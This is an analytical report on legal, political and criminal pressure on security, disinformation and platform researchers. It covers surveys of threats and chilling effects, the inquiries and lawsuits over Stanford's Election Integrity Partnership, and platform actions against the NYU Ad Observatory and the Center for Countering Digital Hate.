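Security researchers look for flaws and leaks in other people's systems, so they too publish findings that companies would often prefer to keep quiet. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 of them and 22 journalists who cover the same subject. Doe and Whittaker both run websites about data breaches and security, and they promoted the questionnaire there and on social media from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. The response rate can't be calculated because the survey used an open link. They expected people who had been threatened to be more eager to answer, and were somewhat surprised that 23% of respondents had never been threatened.

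The other 77%, or 86 people, had received at least one threat. Doe and Whittaker give two figures for legal threats, "half" and 69%, which seem to contradict each other. Both probably describe the same 59 people, who are 53% of all 112 respondents and 69% of the 86 who had received any threat. The report applies the 69% to "survey respondents" in general, so a reader could mistake it for the share of all respondents. The lower figure is the correct one for that share, though it includes threats to respondents' employers, which the question also covered.

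Most legal threats did not reach court. Of those who had faced them, 79% had received an email, a call or something similar, 69% a formal demand or letter, and 17% a subpoena or other demand for information. Only 8%, about five people, reported a lawsuit, so court records would miss nearly all of these threats.

Criminals had threatened 39 people, 25 of them with violence against themselves or their families. Six thought the threats were credible, and the FBI had warned four of those six. Three had been swatted, meaning a hoax call had sent armed police to their home. Fewer than half of the 39 had contacted law enforcement.

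The table applies the earlier correction to each survey. The factor of three is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Survey | Who could answer | Answered | Reported attacks or threats | Share if affected people were three times as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, 2022 | Authors of COVID-19 papers | 510 | 38% | 17% |
| Science Media Centre Spain, 2024 | Experts the centre had contacted | 237 | 51% | 26% |
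| CITR, 2025 | Independent technology researchers | 91 | Nearly 70% | About 43% |
| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | Anyone who saw the link | 112 | 77% | 52% |

The definitions differ too much to rank the professions by this table. The Spanish survey counts insults, and Doe and Whittaker's counts letters to an employer. But even with a heavy correction, between a sixth and a half of people in these exposed groups have experienced hostility because of their work. The surveys don't show how many of them faced a campaign and how many received a single angry email.

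### Withdrawing work and avoiding topics

Most people who were threatened did not retract or change their work, which Doe and Whittaker describe as encouraging. This was true of 63% of those who received a legal threat and 85% of the researchers threatened by criminals. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting.

These results are compatible because they count different people and concern different behaviour. The 63% is a share of the 59 people who had received legal threats, and the other 22 or so retracted or changed something. The 44% is a share of all 112 people, or 49. Even if those 49 include all 22, another 27 were affected by fear without having changed anything over a legal threat. Some of the 27 may have given in to criminals instead, but others had received no threats to give in to. One journalist who had received no threats from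 criminals had avoided writing about certain entities for fear of retaliation.

Surveys that asked only about retraction would miss most of any chilling effect, because a researcher who avoids a topic produces nothing to retract and leaves no draft, letter or correction behind. A threat that arrives after publication is also unlikely to change the findings, but the memory of it can influence every later choice of subject.

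Asking whether fear has "affected" someone's work has the opposite fault, because the word is too broad. It could mean abandoning an investigation or calling a lawyer before publishing. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena no longer submits anything under their own name, so they lose credit, but the findings still get out. Other respondents avoided trouble by trying every way to reach a system's owner before publishing, which is good practice anyway.

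A retraction isn't always a loss to the public, because some threats are justified. Doe and Whittaker's questionnaire asked people whether theirs were. The researcher doesn't always make the decision, either. Some employers retracted work because they did not want to fight a lawsuit, and one news outlet did so to avoid revealing a source in court. People who rated their concern at five or below out of ten tended to keep their work up, while those above five were split. A worried researcher whose employer is determined to keep the work up may well hold out longer than a calm one whose employer wants the dispute to end.

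The largest survey that asked directly about avoiding topics concerned government policy, not online abuse. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports answers from 4,003 researchers at American universities and colleges, collected between September and November 2025. Across the country, 20% agreed that in the past five years they had "avoided pursuing certain topics" because of changes in state law or policy. In the 21 states that had by then passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender, 29% agreed.

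Because these laws mainly limit teaching, much of the avoidance in research seems to go beyond what they forbid, which makes it a good example of a chilling effect. In the same states, 48% said the laws limited their academic freedom in research, while 29% had avoided a topic. Many people evidently feel constrained but do not avoid topics, which is a reason to give less weight to surveys that ask only about feelings.

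Ithaka S+R's sample is eight times the size of *Science*'s, but a larger sample doesn't correct for people who don't respond. The survey went to 225,663 addresses and received 4,003 usable responses, or 1.8%. By the same calculation as before, the true share who avoided topics could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99%. If avoiders were three times as likely to respond as other researchers, it would be about 8%.

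Two things make the result more believable than that range suggests. The questions about academic freedom were part of a long questionnaire on collaboration, support and motivation, so a grievance about politics was less likely to be someone's reason for replying. The answers also varied plausibly by subject. The odds of having avoided a topic were more than twice as high for education and nursing researchers as for social scientists, and about a third as high for mathematicians. If the answers had only reflected anger about state politics, mathematicians would presumably have reported avoiding topics too. Computer scientists did not differ clearly from social scientists. Communications researchers, some of whom study online platforms, had about one and a half times the odds of social scientists, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ithaka S+R accounted for race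 and gender.

The survey also found that 11% of respondents were looking for a job outside academia, or for an academic post in another state or country, because of the restrictions. People who look for jobs often stay where they are, so this is a better measure of discontent than of departures. It is still more careful than most figures on the subject because Ithaka S+R excluded people who wanted to move for other reasons.

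### Fear and the reason people give

An earlier survey, which CITR ran for Reuters in September 2023, shows why it is worth asking people for their reasons. X had ended free academic access to its data and had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about it. CITR emailed its members and several academic mailing lists, and 167 researchers responded. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing, according to the Reuters reporter Sheila Dang.

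Of the 167 respondents, 104 worried about possible legal action. By coincidence, the cancelled, stalled and moved projects also total 104, so the two numbers are easy to confuse. Samuel, writing two years later, says most researchers cited fear of being sued as the reason their studies were disrupted. Dang, however, reports that most respondents worried about legal action, but that the reason a majority gave for cancelling or pausing their work was the loss of data access. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, gives the share with legal worries as about half or a little more, lower than the 62% that Dang's figures imply.

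On this evidence, the loss of data tools damaged research on X more than fear of lawsuits did, but the two reasons can overlap. One researcher studying how people discuss rape on X moved to another platform both because of legal risk and because data collected without X's official tool might not be scientifically valid. Scraping was the obvious substitute for the lost tool, but fear of a lawsuit made it less attractive. Some of the cancellations that people blamed on data access might therefore not have happened if X had been less inclined to sue.

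Harassed researchers may withdraw from public speech more often than from research. Cosmos' *Trolling abuse of scientists during the pandemic* reports that about 40% of COVID-19 scientists in the Australian survey, and about 60% in the international survey modelled on it, said abuse had affected their willingness to speak to the media. In the Spanish survey, some scientists whose credibility was attacked gave up outreach. Starbird's team likewise turned down interviews but continued its research.

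Surveys probably miss researchers who have left the field, since they are unlikely to still be on its mailing lists. Some of CITR's members have given sworn accounts of dropping work. These accounts include individual detail that survey answers leave out, but they can't be used to estimate how many researchers have dropped work.

### Platform staff and AI risk researchers

CITR's surveys provide little information about trust and safety staff because its members work outside technology companies, as its director, Brandi Geurkink, explained to Hendrix (2024) in *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*. Security researchers and scientists who appear in the media are useful comparisons, but they do different jobs. Searches turned up no survey of harassment among platform staff or AI risk researchers. One may exist, for example inside a company that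 does not want to publish it.

The closest survey covers volunteers. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators on Mastodon and other social networks made up of separately run, connected servers, surveys them every year. Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* covers 184 services and communities with about seven million accounts and 290 moderators. The question about respondents' roles got 110 answers, so probably not many more people than that took part.

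One in five reported trauma or burnout, the same share as in IFTAS (2024), whose survey covered 183 services. IFTAS attributes persistent burnout to volunteers working alone, without training, and seeing large amounts of distressing material. Harassment could also be a cause, but the published results do not include a figure for it. IFTAS says in *The Moderator Experience*, a short appeal for people to take the survey, that it asks moderators about their wellbeing, support and the pressures they face. A moderator threatened by strangers and one who has seen too many disturbing images could therefore both appear in the results as burnt out.

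The report has more data on safeguards. Among services with at least two moderators, two thirds had no formal agreement on what each person does, and more than 40% had no written guidance on moderation decisions. About 30% of respondents moderated for a registered business, and only 5% of those businesses provided business or liability insurance. A few services had dealt with libel complaints or requests from the FBI. Respondents ranked personal digital safety tools eighth out of ten tools and services, behind help with spam, child sexual abuse material and hate speech. This may be because harassment of moderators is a smaller worry on these networks than the volume of bad posts, or because volunteers think first about protecting their users.

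Fewer people may also be starting as moderators. Newcomers made up 8.6% of moderators in 2025, down from 18.4% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of active accounts per moderator rose from 1,200 to 3,500. IFTAS warns that the change in accounts per moderator could reflect moderators leaving, more accounts, or a different mix of services answering the survey. A few very large servers joining the survey would be enough to produce it.

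A platform company could properly survey its staff without much technical difficulty, because it has a complete list of current staff and addresses for many former ones, and would know who had not replied. It could ask about specific acts over the past year, such as a threat or the publication of a home address, and then ask which projects or decisions people had dropped as a result. But staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may not believe that an employer's questionnaire is anonymous, and a company that finds a high rate of threats may later have to produce that record in court. An outside body would have more credibility, but it would need the companies to hand over their lists. AI risk researchers are a small group, so someone could compile a list of them from publications and staff pages, although that list would also be useful to anyone who wanted to harass them.

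## Case histories: the inquiries into election disinformation research

The campaign against Kate Starbird grew out of the Election Integrity Partnership, a project that also led to a two-year congressional inquiry and a lawsuit that lasted more than three years. By mid-2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had started the project, had given up rapid work on elections. Many of the project's files and thousands of pages of testimony are now public, so outsiders can check much of what each side says about it.

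### The Partnership's work in 2020

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership came from four Stanford students who had been volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps officials protect election systems. No federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims about voting, especially claims that started inside the United States. In early summer 2020 the students took this problem to the leaders of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied misuse of the internet. The Observatory consulted CISA and recruited three partners: the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The four organizations formed the partnership on 26 July, 100 days before the election, according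 to its final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021).

About 120 people, many of them students, took part in the Partnership. They opened a "ticket", a case file in ordinary project-management software, for each suspicious claim. A junior analyst archived the posts, looked for a published fact-check and decided whether the claim was in scope. The scope covered claims about how to vote, intimidation of voters, encouragement of fraud and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate, but not remarks about the candidates' character. A senior analyst then traced where the claim had started and how it was spreading, and a manager chose between watching it, publishing something about it, asking election officials, and telling a platform. Staff at Facebook, Twitter, Google, TikTok and a few other companies could log in and see any ticket on which someone had tagged them. The Partnership's policy was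 to tag a company only when a post seemed to break that company's own published rules.

Outsiders could also file tickets. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that gathered reports from state and local election officials, filed 101 of the 639 tickets in scope. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, the NAACP and the Democratic National Committee filed others. Renée DiResta, then the Observatory's research manager, writes that the Partnership invited both parties' national committees to send tips (DiResta, 2026, *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*). The Partnership's list of groups that sent tips does not include the Republican committee.

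In December 2020 the Partnership ran a program that visited all 4,832 links in its tickets. Platforms had taken no visible action on 65%, labelled 21% (roughly 1,000 posts) and put 1% behind a warning. Another 13% (roughly 600 posts) were gone. The program could not tell posts that companies removed from posts that users deleted themselves, which inflates the count of removals. It also could not detect posts that companies had quietly shown to fewer people, which leads to an undercount of company action. The companies might also have found the same posts themselves, so the count does not establish that the reports made any difference.

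The project's work was public almost two years before Congress took an interest in it. The University of Washington (2021) announced the final report in March 2021, describing a coalition that had identified, tracked and responded to false claims about voting. The report itself listed flagging violations to platforms among the project's outputs.

### The critics' case

Most false statements are lawful in the United States, and the First Amendment forbids the government to suppress them simply for being false. It does not bind private groups, so an agency that wants a lawful post removed has a reason to let someone else ask. The Partnership's report noted that domestic disinformation "would likely be excluded from law enforcement action under the First Amendment", and presented the limited federal role as a gap for outside groups to fill. A critic can fairly read this as private people doing,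 with the government's encouragement, what the Constitution forbids the government to do.

Documents that came out later made this reading more plausible. Five days after the launch, Graham Brookie, head of the Atlantic Council's lab, wrote in an email that the group had set up the Partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA", according to Taibbi's *Big Brother Is Flagging You* (2023), which cites a House report. Four of the students involved also worked for CISA, according to *New Documents Reveal US Department Of Homeland Security Conspiracy To Violate First Amendment*, published in the newsletter Public. Public also printed messages in which the Partnership advised companies to remove or label posts, and in one case to stop an account from tweeting for 12 hours. A ticket about a post on mail-in ballots in Georgia went to several platforms and listed a CISA task force among its recipients,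 according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election 'censorship' group in private testimony*. Twitter later removed the post.

Fewer than 1% of the tickets involved foreign interference, so nearly all concerned what Americans were telling one another about their own election. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of the tickets. Some of the posts were well meant, including one whose advice about marks on ballots was wrong in some places. An analyst tagged both Facebook and Twitter on it. By the Partnership's own analysis, most of the influential accounts that repeatedly spread false claims were on the right, so its reports fell mainly on one side in the middle of a campaign. A company that fears regulation may also pay more attention to a group that works with DHS than to an ordinary user who clicks "report".

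On this view, Congress had good reason to investigate. A federal agency had been in contact with a project that tried to get election speech removed, and only Congress could compel everyone involved to explain. The Partnership had published totals and examples, but the public got the individual tickets because the House committee released them.

The researchers have good replies to some of these criticisms. They have free speech rights too, and telling a company that a post breaks its rules is speech. Facebook, Twitter, Google and TikTok each answered at least three quarters of the reports sent to them, but platforms took no visible action on most of the reported links. The political imbalance may reflect who was making false claims about voting in 2020, when the president was among the most active. But the Partnership conceded that its tickets reflected the biases of the people able to file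 them, including which states and communities they chose to watch, so it cannot use its own data to settle whether this explains the imbalance.

DiResta overstates one point in her defence. She writes that platforms took down almost nothing but threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The Partnership's report did find high removal rates for all three, but it also found that about half of the links making unfounded claims about rejected ballots were gone, and those were neither threats nor fraud against voters.

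### From the Twitter Files to the subpoenas

In late 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, gave internal company documents to a few writers, including Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger. Their articles, the "Twitter Files", described a system of government censorship aimed at conservatives. DiResta traces the part about the Partnership to Mike Benz, a former State Department official who had claimed on his own site that it got 22 million tweets censored. She says this number came from a post-election analysis that counted every tweet in the most viral rumours. The tickets contained 4,832 links across all platforms, so the claim was at least 4,500 times too high.

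Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and set up a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, chaired by Jim Jordan, who also chaired the Judiciary Committee. The panel's first three subpoenas went to the administration, and Democrats were already accusing Jordan of using them to score political points, according to Roll Call's *Republicans defend quick use of subpoenas in House panel probe* (2023). Taibbi and Shellenberger testified in March. Stanford received a letter and then a subpoena for its emails with the executive branch and technology platforms, DiResta told AFP, and several of her colleagues sat through hours-long private interviews.

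A House report also criticized the Center for Internet Security, which replied that it served election officials of every political affiliation, as Mitchell (2023) reported in *Center for Internet Security cites nonpartisan role assisting states on election disinformation*. The House Judiciary Committee published its report on the Partnership on 6 November 2023, along with the ticket data. The subcommittee had a budget of roughly $20 million, and its final report in December 2024 ran to 17,019 pages, mostly transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*. In Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024), the subcommittee took credit for protecting Americans against censorship.

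The inquiry has a mixed result on the questions proposed earlier for telling scrutiny from harassment. Its stated purpose, finding out whether officials had used researchers to suppress speech, was legitimate. DiResta calls the demand very broad, but an investigator of that question would need emails with officials and platforms. The inquiry also produced material that others can check, and DiResta herself uses the tickets Jordan released to argue that the government had made no demands.

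The inquiry looks worst in its effect on junior people. According to DiResta, strangers doxxed and harassed students who had worked on the project. The Partnership had named them in its 2021 report, so their involvement was public before Jordan's inquiry, but a national accusation of censorship gave hostile people a reason to look for them. Public evidence does not show whether the committee could have prevented this.

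### The figure of 91 subpoenas

People sometimes cite 91 subpoenas as a measure of the pressure on researchers. In a 2024 interview with AFP, DiResta said that she had seen "a statistic that something like 91 subpoenas" had come from the committee. Her remark alone is hearsay, but the number almost certainly comes from the Center for American Progress' *Despite Defying His Own Lawful Subpoena*. The liberal think tank used the committee's website and records from Democratic staff to count at least 91 subpoenas that Jordan had issued in the 2023–24 Congress.

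The 91 subpoenas cover everything Jordan was investigating, including Fani Willis, the Georgia prosecutor who had charged Donald Trump, and a former prosecutor in Manhattan. The number sent to disinformation researchers was certainly much smaller, but the total is still a reasonable measure of how freely Jordan used his subpoena power.

By 2026 his committee was mostly pursuing other subjects. In March he wrote to ten technology companies, including OpenAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, so Republicans will lose the chair in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, and a Democratic chair is unlikely to renew these.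 But the new chair will have the same powers and could use them against the groups that accused the researchers.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlement that followed

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022, alleging that officials had pressured platforms into censoring posts about COVID-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. The researchers were not defendants, but the plaintiffs' allegations included their work. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee in Louisiana, barred much of the federal government from many kinds of contact with platforms. He wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". An appeals court narrowed his order but agreed that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably suppressed millions of lawful posts.

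In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It ruled on standing, which requires people who sue to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often used their own judgment, so the plaintiffs could not trace most of their injuries to officials. Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist, came closest to doing so, but she could not show a substantial risk that the injury would recur. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous", as DiResta (2026) recounts in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*.

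The ruling weakened the evidence for a censorship campaign, but the Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, and it did not rule on the researchers' conduct. Researchers who call the ruling a vindication are therefore overstating it, and so are critics who say the Court merely dodged the question on a technicality. The central factual claim in the censorship argument is that posts came down because of government pressure. The plaintiffs failed to prove this for their own posts, even after a judge sympathetic to them had allowed extensive discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence.

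Trump's return to office changed the government's side of the case. Two of the original plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the suit because they had taken jobs in the health agencies they were suing. According to *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (McFarland, 2026), the remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and the case ended two days later. The Republican congresswoman Harriet Hageman told McFarland that the government's conduct had been "pretty blatant".

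The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* is much narrower than the dispute it settled. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten those platforms with punishment to make them suppress the posts, or direct or veto the platforms' decisions about them. The agencies may still give companies information, and officials may still call a post false, provided that they attach no threat. If they break the terms, the court can only order them to withdraw the offending statement.

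The decree's introduction quotes Trump's executive order accusing the previous administration of censorship, but under a later clause, nothing in the document is an admission or evidence that any allegation is true. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) nevertheless announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* emphasised the more than 20,000 pages of documents that the suit had uncovered. Those documents are better evidence than a settlement that both sides wanted. DiResta makes this point about the settlement forcefully. She has an obvious interest, but the text of the decree supports her.

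### *Hines v. Stamos*

On 2 May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers in the same court on behalf of Hines and Jim Hoft, the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included Stanford, DiResta, Starbird, Graphika, the Atlantic Council and the Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos. The plaintiffs sought damages for a class of people they alleged were victims of mass surveillance and censorship. Private parties cannot ordinarily violate the First Amendment, so the plaintiffs' argument depended on the researchers having acted together with the government.

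In December 2024, 19 months after the filing, Doughty refused to dismiss the case and allowed discovery on whether the plaintiffs had standing. America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council* presented the ruling as a major success, but the discovery weakened its clients' case for standing. Hines's content appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope because it had nothing to do with the election. No document showed that anyone had reported any of her posts to a platform.

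Hoft had a better argument, since 19 tickets involved his site or its accounts. In some of them, the researchers had recommended that platforms remove posts. Platforms replied in some cases that they were reviewing the post or that it broke no rule, and in others that they had acted on it. In one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the report arrived. But no ticket showed that a platform had acted because of the researchers. Twitter suspended Hoft in February 2021, months after the monitoring had ended, and nothing in the files connected the suspension to the monitoring.

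Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He agreed with the defendants that discovery had turned up no factual basis for concluding that they had coerced any platform over the plaintiffs' posts. His earlier rulings had favoured Hines and Hoft, which makes this one more persuasive. According to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, he first dismissed the suit with prejudice, then changed the order to "without prejudice" and gave no reason. The change allows the plaintiffs to sue again. As in *Murthy*, the ruling concerned standing, so no court has decided how closely researchers may work with an agency before their reports count as the government's.

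Hines and Hoft were plaintiffs in both cases, which were before the same judge and ended 14 weeks apart. The government agreed with them and settled one case, but they lost the other, in which the defendants contested the facts. The Justice Department repeated its position in May 2026, when it settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, and condemned "unlawful government coercion" of social media companies.

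### What it cost, and the end of the Observatory's election work

Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers, and its staff spent time collecting documents and preparing for interviews for the inquiry and the suits. DiResta writes that she lost her job because of the attacks and that some of her co-defendants endured years of stress and hostile requests for their records. In *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, Jackson (2024) estimated that lawsuits had named only a dozen or so prominent researchers, but he found that some academics who had not been sued decided not to publish finished work after their universities warned that they might not cover legal costs.

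Stamos left as director in November 2023, citing the toll of the political pressure. In June 2024 Stanford let the contracts of DiResta and many other staff expire, and it decided not to continue rapid research on elections. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" The university denied that it was dismantling the Observatory. It kept its child safety work, an academic journal and an annual conference, and said the founding grants were running out and it was looking for more money.

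The timing suggests that Stanford did not close the programme to stop the legal bills. The *Hines* case had been running for 13 months when the contracts ended, and it continued for another two years, through all of discovery. Cutting staff cannot end a lawsuit about work done in 2020, but it could reduce the risk of new ones. A university that had just fought over one election might well have wanted to avoid a fight over another in the same year.

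### Stanford and Washington

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public faced much of the same trouble. Starbird was a defendant in *Hines* and told the House committee in a long interview that she would have left the work if she had children. Her centre nevertheless studied rumours about the 2024 election.

| | Stanford Internet Observatory | Center for an Informed Public |
|---|---|---|
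| Leaders in 2020 | A former technology executive and salaried research staff, under a larger centre that two professors directed | Three professors who had founded it |
| Role in the Partnership | Started it and managed it, with 38 student assistants | A partner, with nine students |
| Funders it thanked in 2021 | Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation | Newmark, the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, federal research grants, Microsoft and others |
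| Legal pressure | House subpoena, long interviews, three lawsuits | Starbird's interview and the *Hines* suit, besides requests under public-records law |
| Election research in late 2024 | Ended | Continuing |

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that professors ran the Washington centre. A professor with tenure keeps a salary when a grant ends, and a university cannot easily remove one for being controversial. DiResta's job ended with her contract. Tenure gives less protection to the rest of a centre, though, since students and staff still depend on grants and may be the first to leave if they feel unsafe.

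The University of Washington also had more sources of money, so losing one foundation would have hurt it less than it would have hurt Stanford. But its federal grants were exposed to pressure from Congress and the administration, and government funders had already shown signs of nervousness. The National Institutes of Health, for example, shelved a $150 million programme of health communication grants in 2023, which some people blamed on political pressure, according to Jackson.

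University backing is harder to compare. Stanford paid for a full legal defence, which many institutions would not have done. DiResta complains that it would not defend the work in public or correct false claims about it, and Jackson also puts most of the blame on the university. Much less is publicly known about what Washington's administrators did for Starbird's team. The centre's survival does not by itself show that they were braver, because it could have survived for other reasons.

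Washington's centre survived subpoenas, a lawsuit and threats, so such pressure does not inevitably close a research centre, even one at the middle of the controversy. The comparison with Stanford does not establish which advantage saved Washington's centre, because it had several at once and they may have worked together. Stanford also started and managed the Partnership and attracted more lawsuits, so it might have suffered more even with the same kind of leadership and funding. More cases would help, particularly a centre run by professors that closed or one run by contract staff that survived.

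### Money or pressure

Stanford's explanation that the money was running out is believable. The Observatory opened in June 2019, and founding grants often last about five years. DiResta told AFP in 2024 that the contracts had lapsed "for funding reasons", although two years later she blamed the attacks. Both can be true. Research centres usually replace expiring grants, and the attacks may have prevented the Observatory from doing so.

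The Stanford Internet Observatory struggled to raise money partly because Stamos, its main fundraiser, had left because of the pressure. Jackson interviewed researchers and funders in the weeks after the news broke and heard that foundations were still willing to pay for disinformation research, but that some universities had stopped asking them to. Samuel's account a year later was gloomier about funders, so their willingness may not have lasted, but the situation in 2024 is what matters for Stanford.

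Stanford kept the Observatory's research on child safety, which had few political opponents, and dropped its rapid research on elections, which had brought the subpoena and the lawsuits. This choice is stronger evidence of Stanford's motives than anything the participants said, because a general shortage of money would have threatened all of the Observatory's work. It is not conclusive, since child safety may also have been easier to fund.

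The Observatory probably shrank when it did because its grants expired, and the pressure was probably a large part of why nobody replaced them. If Stamos had stayed and Stanford had sought new money for election research, some version of the programme would likely have survived. That conclusion would be much weaker if evidence showed that foundations had turned down a serious proposal from Stanford for reasons unrelated to the controversy.

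## Court files: lawsuits by platforms and the loss of data

The pressure on the election researchers came from politicians and activists. A platform can do more to researchers than either group, because it owns the data, sets the terms for using it, and can quickly shut a researcher's account or sue.

Most platforms' terms of service forbid scraping. A researcher who opens an account and scrapes anyway has arguably broken a contract, even if the resulting report is entirely true. To win a defamation case in the United States, a well-known company has to prove that a statement was false and that the author knew it or recklessly ignored the truth. A contract claim is attractive to a company that dislikes a report because it requires neither. A company can also sue over harm to its business, for example by alleging that a misleading report drove away its customers.

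Court files are good evidence of what a company alleged and when, and of what the judge thought of the allegations. They omit disputes that ended with a letter, which were far more common in Doe and Whittaker's survey. They also overrepresent defendants who could afford to resist.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The best-known dispute between a platform and academic researchers never reached a court. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and the company's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's public archive of political adverts left out most targeting information and missed adverts that nobody had declared as political.

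In October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook wrote to the researchers demanding that they stop collecting data and delete what they had. They refused, and in August 2021 the company disabled their accounts and their access to its data tools. According to Edelson and McCoy, this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project. Edelson said the ban came hours after she had told the company they were studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

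Facebook said it was protecting privacy, because the extension gathered information about users who had never agreed to it. The company had reason to be careful, because a few years earlier an academic's personality quiz had supplied the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the scandal led to a $5 billion settlement with the FTC. But the users the extension gathered information about were mainly advertisers, whose names appear on their adverts anyway. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and said it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

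Facebook also cited its obligations under the FTC settlement. Two days after the ban, a senior FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and the company conceded that the settlement had not required the ban. The privacy argument was weak and the ban applied to named critics, so retaliation is a reasonable reading. But the October 2020 demand came long before the January 6 study, so that study cannot be the whole explanation.

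Facebook never sued, and the extension kept working because it ran in volunteers' own browsers. AlgorithmWatch, a smaller organisation in Berlin, had used a similar extension to study how Instagram chooses which pictures to show people. By its account, Facebook told it in May 2021 that the project broke the company's terms and that the matter might have to become more formal. Facebook denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a case against a company of that size, ended the project in July and deleted the data. It went public only in August, after the New York ban made news. Without its statement, outsiders would have had no document showing that the study had been in danger.

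### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had reported an increase in antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech on the platform after Elon Musk bought it. X accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers and of picking posts selectively to make false claims about the site, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. CCDH's head has separately gone to court to prevent his deportation from the United States.

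Those accusations sound like defamation, but X's complaint, filed in San Francisco on 31 July 2023, instead alleged breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, according to the digital rights group EFF. X said that CCDH had scraped the site and used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a commercial tool for analysing posts. It wanted CCDH to pay for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising, according to YubaNet.

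Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case on 25 March 2024, less than eight months after X filed it (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He used California's anti-SLAPP law to strike the contract claim before the two sides had to exchange evidence. He found that the claim failed on damages because scraping had not driven away X's advertisers. Any who left because of CCDH did so after reading what it published. Breyer concluded that X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to prove what defamation law requires.

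His reasoning does not make scraping lawful. A platform could still block a scraper's account or sue over the actual cost of the scraping. In a brief filed with the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, the Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar argument that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or to collect damages for reputational harm alone.

X appealed. MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports the company's argument that the case is about "data security" and not speech. This argument is stronger than X's critics usually allow. CCDH allegedly got into a paid tool with a login that was not its own, and a rule against scraping would do little if it didn't apply to scrapers who publish criticism. X has also sued scrapers who had not criticised it. In May 2024 it lost a case over commercial data scraping, partly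 because of copyright law, as Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) recounts. So X evidently objects to scraping itself, but that doesn't explain why it sought damages from CCDH for lost advertising.

A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 30 September 2026, two and a half years after the dismissal, and appeared sceptical of X's position. One judge questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that X could hold the nonprofits liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

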